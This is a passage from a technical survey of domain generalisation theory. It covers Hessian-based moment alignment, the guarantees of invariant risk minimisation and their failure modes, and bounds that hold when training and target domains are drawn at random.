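### Closed-form moment alignment

Chen and colleagues use the whole Hessian of the classifier head. Their method, *closed-form moment alignment* (CMA), minimises

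$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[L_i+\alpha\,\big\|\nabla L_i-\overline{\nabla L}\big\|_2^2+\beta\,\big\|H_i-\overline H\big\|_F^2\Big],$$

where $\overline{\nabla L}$ and $\overline H$ are averages over the source domains. With $\beta=0$ it is gradient matching, and with $\alpha=0$ it is Hessian matching.

The name refers to explicit formulas for the derivatives. Let $x$ be the feature vector of one example, $p$ the vector of predicted class probabilities and $y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k-y_k)x$, and the Hessian for all the weights is

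$$H=\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\otimes xx^\top .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product. Here it makes one block for each pair of classes, equal to $xx^\top$ multiplied by the first matrix's entry for that pair. Averaging the product over a domain's examples gives $H_i$ without sampling or extra backpropagation.

The direct version of CMA forms the full Hessian, which takes a lot of memory. With 512 features and 65 classes, the Hessian has 33,280 rows and as many columns, or about 1.1 billion entries. A second version avoids forming this matrix by expanding the squared norm into inner products between the Hessians of individual examples, which factorise. If $A$ and $A'$ are the class matrices $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ of two examples with features $x$ and $x'$, the inner product is $\mathrm{tr}(AA')\,(x\cdot x')^2$. This must be calculated for every pair of examples.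 On a benchmark with 65 classes, the second version used less than 14 gigabytes, whereas the direct one needed about 75. On PACS, which has seven classes, a training step took 0.36 seconds with ERM, 0.73 with the direct version, 1.17 with the second version and 7.3 with Hutchinson's method.

Like the gradient penalty, the Hessian penalty depends on the scale of the features. Making the features ten times smaller and the head ten times larger leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. If the curvature comes from the data, the bound doesn't improve either. With cross-entropy, confident predictions also shrink the penalty, because the Hessian contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The Hessians of all domains can therefore agree merely because they are all close to zero.

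For squared error on fixed features, the Hessian does not depend on the head. In the worked example, the CMA Hessian penalty is $\beta/4$ for every $\theta$, so it does not affect which head training selects. The penalty can reduce the Hessian term only by changing the features. This is why Chen and colleagues, when they fine-tune whole networks, compute the penalties at the head but backpropagate their gradients through the layers below.

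## What does invariant risk minimisation guarantee, and what happens when invariance is only approximate?

The bounds from gradients and curvature apply to targets that are mixtures of the sources. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for more distant domains, such as the one that fixes $X_2$ at a million. The theorems about IRM guarantee good predictions in every domain where the stable relation holds, however far that domain lies from the sources. But most assume that the relation holds exactly and that training satisfies IRM's constraint exactly.

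### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove the basic result for the model

$$Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_1,Z_2),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The developer sees only $X$, a linear scrambling of the stable variables $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. The coefficients $\gamma$ and the scrambling $S$ are the same in every domain, and some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$. There is then an ideal weight vector $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot X=\gamma\cdot Z_1$.

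Suppose the features are $\Phi X$, where the matrix $\Phi$ has rank $r$, and a head $w$ is optimal on them in every source domain. Let $u=\Phi^\top w-\beta$ be the difference between the predictor's weights and the ideal ones. Setting the gradient to zero in domain $i$ gives

$$\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_i[XX^\top]\,u-\mathbb{E}_i[X\varepsilon]\big)=0 .$$

The vector in brackets therefore lies in the null space of $\Phi$, which has $d-r$ dimensions if $X$ has $d$ dimensions. *Linear general position* is the assumption that there are more than $d-r+d/r$ source domains and that, for every nonzero $u$, these vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Under this assumption, $u$ must be zero, so the predictor is the ideal one, which is optimal on its features in every domain of the model. Given enough domains, only exceptional combinations of second moments violate the assumption.

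"Enough" can be a lot. With 512 inputs and features of rank 1, the theorem requires more than 1,023 domains, and with rank 256 more than 258. Particular problems may need fewer. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the theorem asks for at least four domains at rank 1, but two suffice. The predictor $v_1X_1+v_2X_2$ has risk $\sigma^2(a-1)^2+\sigma^2(v_2-1)^2+v_2^2$, where $a=v_1+v_2$. The gradient in IRMv1 is

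$$2\sigma^2\big(a^2-a+v_2^2-v_2\big)+2v_2^2 .$$

If this is zero for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, then $v_2=0$ and $v_1$ is either 0 or 1. The IRM solution is $v_1=1$, which has the lower risk.

### Beyond linear regression

Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a nonlinear version of general position but could not prove one. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the difficulty by assuming the step that general position was meant to supply. They split the input into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and consider every domain with a given distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$. IRM, in their version, minimises the total source risk over continuous features $\Phi$ for which the distribution of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ is the same in all the sources. They prove that any exact solution has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all domains, under four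 conditions for squared error:

- Features that are invariant across the sources are invariant across all domains.
- The sources together cover every value of $X_1$.
- The features have at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
- The density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

The result depends mainly on the first condition. Toyota and Fukumizu note that this condition does not hold in general, and that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their setting. When it does hold, continuous invariant features can depend only on $X_1$, because the set of all domains is so large that any feature using $X_2$ fails to be invariant in some domain.

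With a narrower set of domains, several predictors can be invariant, and IRM may pick the wrong one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of domains in which $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant. The loss of $0.3X_1$ is always 0.47, while that of $0.3X_2$ is $0.47+0.09\,t$, where $t$ ranges from $-1/6$ to $1/3$ across domains. If every source domain has negative $t$, IRM chooses $0.3X_2$, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst domain. This is only about 0.03 more than the loss of $0.3X_1$, but adding more source domains with negative $t$ would not remove the difference.

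For cross-entropy, Toyota and Fukumizu replace the condition on the density with one requiring at least two labels to be possible for every value of $X_1$. This excludes problems in which the stable features determine the label, such as classifying clear photographs of cows and camels. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues study such problems in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) and find that linear classification needs stronger assumptions than linear regression.

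In their example, the stable feature $x_s$ is 0 or 1 and equals the label. A spurious feature $x_e$ is also 0 or 1 and usually agrees with it, at a rate that varies by domain. A classifier predicts 1 if

$$w_s\big(x_s-\tfrac12\big)+w_e\big(x_e-\tfrac12\big)\ge0 .$$

Every classifier with $w_s>|w_e|$ makes no errors in any source domain, so all of them satisfy IRM's constraint when the risk is the error rate. Adding more domains of the same kind rules none of them out. For example, the classifier with $w_s=1$ and $w_e=0.01$ makes errors only once $x_e$ reaches 50.5 in a new domain.

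Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee generalisation in linear classification if the target's stable features may fall outside the region the sources cover, because several boundaries can separate the source data equally well. Linear regression does not need this overlap, because a line fitted on one range also fixes the predictions outside it. Even when the stable features overlap, invariance is not enough if the spurious features can take new values, as in the example. The remedy is an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours features carrying little information about the input. The classifier's score takes two values if $w_e=0$ and four otherwise, so the constraint favours $w_e=0$.

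### Finite data and a relaxed constraint

IRM also has to estimate its constraint from samples. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ERM need. If the mean of $Y$ given the full input is the same in every domain (covariate shift), both methods converge to the same predictor at similar rates. For a million candidate predictors with losses of at most 1, the paper's bounds require about 14,000 examples for ERM to come within 0.1 of the lowest risk with 95% confidence, and about 550 more for IRM if the tolerance on its penalty is not too small.

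If the inputs include effects of $Y$ or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. For IRM, Ahuja and colleagues allow the average squared gradient to be as large as $\epsilon/2$ instead of zero. In the linear model, the learned weights are then within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ideal ones, given a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The theorem allows the constraint to be enforced approximately, but it still assumes that the relation between $Y$ and the stable variables is exactly invariant in the underlying distributions.

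It also requires a stronger form of general position. Let $Q(u)$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $\mathbb{E}_i[XX^\top]u-\mathbb{E}_i[X\varepsilon]$. The smallest eigenvalue of $QQ^\top$ must be at least $1/(4\pi)$ whenever $\|u\|^2\ge\epsilon$, where $\pi\le1$ reflects how evenly the data are spread over the domains. In the directions that recover $Z_1$, the term $\mathbb{E}_i[X\varepsilon]$ is zero, and what remains shrinks with $u$. So if the second moment of $X$ is at most 1 in every direction, the condition requires at least $1/(4\epsilon)$ domains, which is 25 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 2,500 for $\epsilon=0.0001$. With a fixed set of domains, we therefore can't make $\epsilon$ as small as we like and keep the guarantee. An extension to polynomial models of degree $p$ requires a number of domains that grows as the $p$-th power of the number of inputs.

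### Too few domains

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows what happens when there are fewer domains than the theorems require, for a model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The stable features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ in every domain, and the $m$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in domain $i$. The input is an invertible function of all these features, and the developer has unlimited data.

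If this function is linear and there are more than $m$ source domains, then, apart from degenerate cases, any linear features that satisfy IRM's constraint with a nonzero head ignore the spurious ones. With $m$ or fewer domains and linearly independent means, IRM fails. The construction looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 such that

$$p\cdot\mu_i=\sigma_i^2\,k\quad\text{for every source domain } i,$$

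with the same number $k$ throughout. The best weight on a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the best weight on the combined feature $p\cdot z$, where $z$ is the vector of spurious features, is $2k$ in every source domain. This feature is exactly invariant across the sources, and adding it to the stable features lowers the risk.

For example, suppose there are two source domains and two spurious features with variance 1, whose means are $(1,0)$ in one domain and $(0,1)$ in the other. The direction $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives $k=0.71$ in both domains. There is also one stable feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the labels are balanced. The accuracies are then as follows.

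| Features in use | Each source domain | New domain with spurious means $(-1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 69% | 69% |
| Stable and spurious | 81% | 19% |
| Spurious | 76% | 8% |

All three classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM ranks the one with 81% above the stable one. A third source domain with means $(1,1)$ would reveal the spurious feature, because the feature's best weight there is twice as large. The coloured digits have two source domains and one spurious feature, colour, which may be why IRM did fairly well on them. Photographs can have far more spurious features than there are source domains available.

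### A near-zero penalty

If the features can be nonlinear, even a large number of domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues place balls around each source mean $\mu_i$ and its negative $-\mu_i$ that together contain nearly all of that domain's data. Inside the balls, the features include only the stable variables. Outside them, the features also include the spurious variables, and the head gives those variables the same weights as ERM would.

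On almost all the source data, this predictor is identical to the ideal one. Take spurious features with variance 1 and balls of radius $\sqrt{cm}$ for some $c>1$. The share of source data outside the balls is then at most

$$\exp\!\big(-m\min(c-1,(c-1)^2)/8\big).$$

For $m=1{,}000$ and $c=1.5$, this is fewer than three examples in a hundred trillion, so no realistic sample would contain one. Only these examples contribute to the gradient, so the penalty, which is the squared gradient, is even smaller.

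If a new domain's mean lies far from the balls, nearly all of its examples fall outside them. With two source domains and the numbers above, the predictor matches ERM on all but about one example in 10,000 when the new mean is at least 134 from each source mean and its negative. That distance is roughly four times the typical distance between an example and its own domain's mean. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97%.

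The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the result depends on source domains that barely overlap, which lets the features in effect memorise where the source data lie. Even so, the theorem shows that a small gradient penalty alone cannot guarantee transfer to distant domains when the features are flexible.

### The gap between IRMv1 and IRM

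IRMv1's penalty depends only on the effect of rescaling the output. Kamath and colleagues show what this can miss, using two-bit inputs modelled on the coloured digits. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, is the label flipped with probability 0.1. The second bit, $X_2$, is the label flipped with probability $\beta$, where $\beta$ is 0.2 in one source domain, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the target.

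Consider predictors $f$ that equal $aX_1$ when the bits agree and $bX_1$ when they disagree. Under squared error, the gradient in IRMv1 is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY].$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two domains satisfies it for every $\beta$. Apart from zero, one solution is $a=b=0.8$, which ignores $X_2$ and is also what full IRM gives. But $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$ also satisfy the equation, as do the same values swapped. The losses in the table are half the squared error.

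| Predictor | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.9$ (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The solution with $a=0.956$ has the lower source loss, so IRMv1 selects it as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows, and IRMv1's reliance on $X_2$ increases with $\lambda$. Adding more source domains with $\beta$ below 0.28 does not change this. Only the confidence of the predictions suffers, because all three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$ and are therefore right 90% of the time, even in the target domain.

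### What small violations do

A small departure from exact invariance can abruptly change the predictor that IRM learns. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to tolerate a slightly wrong model. They argued that its objective changes smoothly with the covariances of the source data, so nearly invariant data should give a nearly invariant solution. But a smooth objective can still have a minimiser that jumps. Kamath and colleagues showed this with three two-bit domains in which $X_1$ has a flip rate of 0.25. They changed the rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similar changes for $X_2$. A change of 0.005 is about one standard error for a flip rate estimated from 7,500 examples. Before the change, IRM with a scalar head learns the invariant predictor $0.5X_1$. Afterwards, only the zero predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. IRMv1 is hardly affected at small $\lambda$, but beyond some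 value of $\lambda$ it also switches abruptly to the zero predictor.

The best multiples of $X_1$ in the three perturbed domains are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no nonzero multiple is optimal in all of them. The exact constraint therefore rules out the old predictor $0.5X_1$, even though it is nearly optimal in every domain. Its gradients are at most 0.005 in absolute value, and its loss exceeds that of the best multiple by at most 0.00005. Predicting zero instead raises the loss from about 0.375 to 0.5.

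We could relax the constraint, but any tolerance also admits predictors that use spurious features. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, suppose we accept gradients up to $g$ in absolute value at $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The expression for the gradient then allows a weight on $X_2$ of up to

$$v_2=\sqrt{1.5\,g}.$$

For $g=0.01$, the weight on $X_2$ is 0.12 and the weight on $X_1$ is 0.97. Rescaling this predictor would lower its risk by only about two millionths in either source domain, so it looks almost perfectly invariant. Its source risks are 7.8 and 15.6, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$ alone, so training selects it over $X_1$ alone. When a new domain fixes $X_2$ at a million, its predictions are off by about 122,000. Keeping that error below 1 requires a tolerance below $7\times10^{-13}$.

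The violation shrinks slowly because it is proportional to the square root of the gradient. In the theorem of Ahuja et al. (2020), the error in the weights is proportional to the gradient itself, but that theorem requires more than two domains.

Even with unlimited data and exact invariance, the IRMv1 minimiser gives $X_2$ some weight at every finite $\lambda$, so some violation is unavoidable. At the invariant predictor, the penalty is at its minimum and therefore flat, while the source risk still falls as $X_2$ gains weight. A small enough step towards $X_2$ therefore lowers the objective.

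### IRM and the gradient-based bound compared

A very different predictor would be acceptable under the gradient-based theory for the same data. If the features are $X_1$ and $X_2$ themselves, the best heads in the two source domains are $(0.09,0.91)$ and $(0.05,0.95)$. Their midpoint has an excess risk of less than 0.01 in each domain, so it is close to an invariant optimal predictor on these features, although it puts nearly all its weight on the spurious feature, $X_2$.

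| Predictor | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Risk at $\sigma^2=15$ | Error from fixing $X_2$ at a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly invariant rule | 1 and 0 | 15 | 0 |
| IRM with tolerance $g=0.01$ | 0.97 and 0.12 | 11.7 | 122,000 |
| Midpoint of the best heads | 0.07 and 0.93 | 0.94 | 931,000 |

The domain with $\sigma^2=15$ has the same second moments as an equal mixture of the sources, so every linear predictor's risk there is the average of its risks on the two sources. On a target like this, the exactly invariant rule has 16 times the midpoint's risk, but the midpoint is useless on the distant target. Which predictor is better therefore depends on which targets matter to the developer.

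| | IRM's theorems | Gradient-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed of the sources | One stable relation, exactly invariant, and enough diverse domains | One head with small gradients in all domains, and curvature of at least $\nu$ |
| Assumed of the target | The same stable relation, with other variables free to change | A mixture of the sources |
| Promise | The lowest worst-case risk over all such targets | A limit on the excess risk of near-optimal heads |
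| Effect of a small violation | A spurious weight, multiplied by the size of the shift | Extra terms that shrink to zero with the gradients |
| Effect of too few domains | The learned predictor may be spurious | The bound still holds, but for fewer targets |

The three-term bound degrades smoothly because a mixture averages the source risks, which cannot magnify an error. IRM's theorems allow the target to move $X_2$ without limit, so any positive weight on $X_2$ can shift predictions without limit. If $|X_2|$ never exceeded some value $c$, the weight of $\sqrt{1.5g}$ would shift predictions by at most $c\sqrt{1.5g}$, and IRM's guarantee would degrade smoothly too. The guarantees therefore behave differently mainly because the two theories cover different sets of targets.

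### Large shifts between training domains

IRM might be unnecessary if the source domains differ greatly from one another, because ERM then comes close to invariant prediction, as Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*. Their main example resembles the one above, with $Y=\gamma Z_1+\text{noise}$ and $Z_2=Y+\text{noise}$. If the two noises have variances $b$ and $c$, ERM puts weight $b/(b+c)$ on the spurious $Z_2$. This weight approaches zero when $c$ is much larger than $b$.

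The calculation is right for one domain, but the weight it gives $Z_2$ depends on the noise in $Z_2$, not on differences between domains. When equally large domains are pooled, the same formula holds with the variances averaged across domains. If two domains are identical, with $b=1$ and $c=100$, $Z_2$ gets a weight of 0.01 even though there is no shift. If both domains have $b=1$ but $c$ is 0.0001 in one and 0.01 in the other, $Z_2$ gets a weight of 0.995, even though the domains differ greatly in Kullback–Leibler divergence, Zheng and Teng's measure of shift.

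They also state that ERM's solution is invariant if the causal relation between inputs and outcome is linear and unaffected by the domain or by hidden variables. The proof assumes that the noise in $Y$ is independent of all the inputs, which is a case of covariate shift. The proof does not hold when the inputs include an effect of $Y$, as their example shows.

Two further theorems are meant to give an upper bound on the share of domains in which a predictor errs, with the bound falling as the shift grows. The proofs use Fano's lemma, which gives a *lower* bound on the average error, as if it gave an upper bound. A larger shift weakens the lower bound, but that only means a small error is no longer ruled out, so the general claim is unproved.

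Zheng and Teng used ERM to train a model on coloured digits, with the colour flipped relative to the label in 10% of one source domain and 20% of the other. The model's accuracy was 28.3% in the unseen domain, where the flip rate was 90%. When they raised the second source domain's flip rate to 50%, accuracy rose to 49.5%, which is still no better than guessing and well below the 64.5% of a model trained on grey images. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the change reduced how often colour agreed with the label in the pooled data from 85% to 70%, which made colour a weaker cue than shape, at 75%.

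ERM pools the data from all training domains, so it cannot use the differences between them. Pooling equal amounts of data with flip rates of 10% and 50% gives the same distribution as pooling two domains that both have a rate of 30%. With enough data, ERM learns the same predictor from either pair, although the first pair has a large shift and the second has none. Only a method that uses the domain labels can benefit from the shift. In the same experiment, a version of IRM with a trainable output scale improved from 15.2% to 57.4%.

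## What can be guaranteed if domains are drawn at random?

The mixture assumption excludes a new hospital with its own scanner, and most of IRM's theorems require a relation that holds exactly. Another approach assumes that the source domains and the target are drawn independently from a probability distribution $\mathcal Q$ over domains. This would fit a large hospital network that picks hospitals at random to supply training data, then uses the predictor at another hospital it also picks at random. Each domain now plays the role that a single example plays in ordinary learning theory.

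Take the cows and camels again. Suppose a classifier that uses the background has an error rate of 5% in most domains but 90% in beach domains, which make up 10% of $\mathcal Q$. The probability that $K$ source domains include no beach is $0.9^K$. That is 66% for four domains, and it drops below 5% only at 29. More generally, if a predictor chosen in advance fails in a share $\gamma$ of all domains, the probability that it succeeds in every source domain is

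$$(1-\gamma)^K\le e^{-\gamma K}.$$

With $K\ge\ln(1/\delta)/\gamma$ domains, the developer therefore discovers the failure with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ allows for an unlucky set of source domains, and $\gamma$ is the share of future domains in which the predictor may still fail. No finite number of domains reduces either to zero. A type of domain that occurs once in a million draws will almost certainly be missing from training, and the guarantee does not limit the risk there.

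A randomly drawn target domain often lies outside the convex hull of the sources. Suppose the mean outcome in each domain is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the $K+1$ domains ($K$ sources and the target) is equally likely to have the largest mean, and equally likely to have the smallest, so the target's mean falls outside the range of the source means with probability $2/(K+1)$. With four sources, that is 40%. Any mixture of the sources has a mean within this range, so a target whose mean falls outside it cannot be a mixture of the sources.

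### Does near-invariance persist in a new domain?

Parulekar and colleagues study features that are $\epsilon$-approximately invariant in the source domains, meaning that one head has a gradient of at most $\epsilon$ in all of them. Will that head also have a small gradient in a new domain drawn at random?

Their domains come from a *linear structural equation model*, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

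$$X_i=\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\beta^{\theta}_{ji}X_j+\eta_i,\qquad X_t=\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(t)}\beta_{jt}X_j+\eta_t .$$

The model has $n$ input variables and a target variable $X_t$, and $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ denotes the direct causes of $X_i$. Each domain corresponds to an intervention $\theta$. A *hard* intervention fixes a variable at some value, and a *soft* one changes the weights of that variable's causes. No intervention changes the equation for $X_t$, so the direct causes of $X_t$ always give an invariant predictor. The features are a subset of the inputs.

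Two examples show why persistence can't be certain. In the first, all the noise terms have variance 1 and

$$X_1=\eta_1,\quad X_2=X_1+\eta_2,\quad X_3=aX_1+bX_2+\eta_3,\quad X_t=X_2+X_3+\eta_t .$$

Interventions change $a$ and $b$. The variable $X_1$ affects $X_3$ along two paths, directly with strength $a$ and through $X_2$ with strength $b$. The best weight for predicting $X_t$ from $X_1$ alone is $1+a+b$. If $a=-b$ in every source domain, the two paths cancel, the best weight is always 1, and $X_1$ looks exactly invariant. In a new domain with $a=b=1$ the best weight is 3, and the old rule has an excess risk of 4. (Parulekar and colleagues name $X_2$ as the misleading feature, but when $a=-b$ its best weight is $1+b/2$, which varies with $b$.)

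In the second example, all the interventions are identical, so the ERM solution is trivially invariant in training, whatever happens under a different intervention.

Drawing domains at random does not prevent either situation, but it makes an unexpected failure in a new domain unlikely. If the paths cancel in many source domains, they probably cancel in most other domains too. In a third example from the same paper, one weight is best in almost every domain but not in all. Let $X_1=1$, let each later variable either copy the one before it or equal 0, with probability ½ each, and let the target follow the last variable. If any link is cut, the best weight on $X_1$ is 0. With 21 variables, all 20 links are intact in about one domain in a million. Seeing that case would take on the order of $2^n$ domains, but a developer who never sees it will rarely meet it later.

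The theorem of Parulekar and colleagues says that the following number of source domains is enough:

$$K=O\!\left(\frac{n^4+\log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}\right).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of source domains, features that are near-invariant in all of them are also near-invariant in a new domain with probability at least $1-\delta'$.

The proof turns invariance into a classification problem. Once the head is fixed, each choice of features gives a yes-or-no answer in each domain: is the gradient at most $\epsilon$? Features that pass in every source domain correspond to a classifier with no training errors. The squared gradient is a polynomial of degree four in the $n$ feature weights, so the test is a linear inequality in at most $(n+1)^4$ products of those weights. This limits the VC dimension, which is the largest number of domains that such tests can label in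 every possible way. Standard learning theory then gives the number of domains. (The paper fixes the head at $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which with one weight per variable would leave only one variable in use. A head of all ones avoids this and leaves the count unchanged.)

As printed, the theorem covers all the surviving choices of features at once, but its proof covers only each one separately. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely domains and 10,000 choices of features, each of which fails in a different domain. After 1,000 source domains, about 90% of the choices survive. Each survivor fails in only one domain in 10,000, but there is about a 90% chance that one of them fails in a new domain. The separate guarantee is enough for a developer who uses a single set of features.

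If interventions are limited, the number of domains no longer depends on $n$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Allowed interventions | Sufficient number of domains | Example with $\delta'=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any that leave the target's equation alone | $n^4/\delta'$ | 100,000 for $n=10$ |
| Hard, on a fixed set of $k$ variables | $k^4/\delta'$ | 810 for $k=3$ |
| Soft, on $k$ variables with at most $d$ causes each | $d^{4k}/\delta'$ | 40,960 for $k=3$, $d=2$ |

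With hard interventions on a fixed set of variables, $k$ numbers describe a domain completely, however many other variables there are. The $n^4$ in the first row is probably far larger than necessary. The features have only $n$ free weights, and standard bounds on the VC dimension of polynomial inequalities grow in proportion to the number of free weights. Using those bounds would replace $n^4$ with a multiple of $n$, though the multiple may be ten or more.

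The developer also has to estimate the gradients. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and no entry of the gradient on a single example exceeds $L$, the sufficient number of examples in each domain is

$$\frac{4nL^2}{\epsilon^2}\left[\log\frac{2nK}{\delta}+n^2\log\!\Big(1+\frac{8n^{3/2}}{\epsilon}\Big)\right].$$

Features whose estimated gradients are at most $\epsilon$ in the source domains then have true gradients of at most $2\epsilon$ in the new domain, with the same probabilities as before. For $n=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 domains, this comes to about 3.2 million examples per domain.

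None of this guarantees a low risk in the target. For example, features that are always zero are invariant in every domain but have no predictive value. If the target risk has curvature of at least $\nu$, a gradient of at most $2\epsilon$ implies an excess risk of at most $2\epsilon^2/\nu$. But this excess is relative to the best head on the same features, and those features may be poor.

Parulekar and colleagues also ran a simulation with seven variables, between 3 and 20 source domains, and 200,000 examples in each domain. Most sets of variables that looked near-invariant in training remained so in most of 100 new domains. They remained near-invariant less often when the new domains came from a different distribution of interventions. The simulation used far fewer domains than the theorem requires, which suggests that the bound is loose, at least for small models.

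### Controlling a quantile of the risk

A developer who cares about target risk can try to control it directly. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat the risk of a predictor $h$ in a random domain $D$ as a random variable and minimise its $\alpha$-quantile:

$$\min_h\ \min\Big\{t:\ \Pr_{D\sim\mathcal Q}\big(L_D(h)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

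The solution's risk is at most $t$ in a share $\alpha$ of domains. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case, apart from domains with probability zero, and $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median.

Suppose another classifier uses the animal's shape and has an error rate of 20% in every domain. The background classifier has a lower average error (13.5%) and a lower 0.9-quantile (5%). But its 0.95-quantile is 90%, so at $\alpha=0.95$ the method chooses the shape classifier. Thus $\alpha$ determines how common a type of failure must be before it affects the choice of predictor.

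The true quantile is unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate it from the source risks. They place a small bell curve on each source risk and add the curves up (kernel density estimation). The resulting distribution has a tail beyond the largest source risk, which allows for target domains with higher risk than any source. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the tail dominates, and training favours predictors whose risks are equal across the sources, as in V-REx. Eastwood and colleagues give conditions under which this limit recovers the causal predictor.

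With few domains, the estimated tail depends heavily on the width of the curves. If three source risks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, curves with a standard deviation of 0.05 put the 0.95-quantile at 0.35, while a standard deviation of 0.1 puts it at 0.41. Three risks give little basis for choosing between these estimates.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for all predictors at once, the estimated $\alpha$-quantile is within $\epsilon_1$ of the true $(\alpha-\epsilon_2)$-quantile. The error $\epsilon_1$ vanishes as the samples in each domain grow, but $\epsilon_2$ vanishes only as the number of domains grows. For a single predictor chosen in advance, and without smoothing, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound for empirical distributions, gives

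$$\epsilon_2=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

With four domains and 95% confidence, $\epsilon_2$ is 0.68, so an estimated 0.9-quantile is only guaranteed to be at least the true 0.22-quantile. Reducing $\epsilon_2$ to 0.05 takes 738 domains. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound needs many domains and rely on experiments to show that the method works with fewer.

### Matching gradients and features

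The gradient-matching penalties also have a justification under random domains. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, bound the probability of a large gap between the source risk $L_S$, averaged over the sources, and the target risk $L_T$. They use *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

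$$\Pr\big(|L_T-L_S|\ge\epsilon\big)\le\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,\lambda\epsilon}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}+\frac{1}{\lambda(1-\lambda)\epsilon}\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{I(\Phi;D)}+2L^*\right).$$

Here $W$ stands for the trained weights, $D_i$ for the $i$-th source domain and $\Phi$ for the features of an example from a random domain $D$. The loss lies between 0 and $M$, and $L^*$ is the lowest average risk any function of the features can achieve.

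The first term is small if the trained weights contain little information about which domains were in the training set. Dong and colleagues show that $I(W;D_i)$ is at most the sum, over all training steps, of the information each update contains about domain $i$. If every domain produces the same distribution of gradients, the updates contain no such information, which is the argument for gradient matching. The second term is small if the features look alike in every domain and still predict the label well, which supports feature matching.

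The assumptions are fairly mild. The sources and the target must come from the same distribution over domains, and the target must be independent of the sources, but the sources may depend on one another. The loss must be bounded and symmetric, and it must satisfy the triangle inequality. The error rate meets these conditions, but cross-entropy and squared error do not.

However, the bound is weak. The factor $1/(\lambda(1-\lambda))$ is at least 4, so the part with $L^*$ is at least $8L^*/\epsilon$. For a gap of 10 percentage points in the error rate, the bound is below 1 only if $L^*$ is below 1.25%. Even with $L^*=0$, the features may reveal at most 0.00125 nats (the natural unit of information) about the domain. Identifying one of four equally likely domains takes 1.39 nats. For the coloured digits, features that keep only the shape have $L^*=25\%$, so the bound exceeds 1 for every possible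 gap. More source domains do not reduce the second term either.

Dong and colleagues conclude that matching gradients alone, or features alone, is insufficient, but their upper bound cannot establish this. A predictor transfers if all the terms in the bound are small, but it may also transfer when one of them is large. Their algorithm penalises differences in both gradients and features and, unlike quantile estimation, can run with only two source domains. However, the guarantee depends on mutual information across the whole of $\mathcal Q$, which can hardly be estimated from two domains.

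### How many domains are enough?

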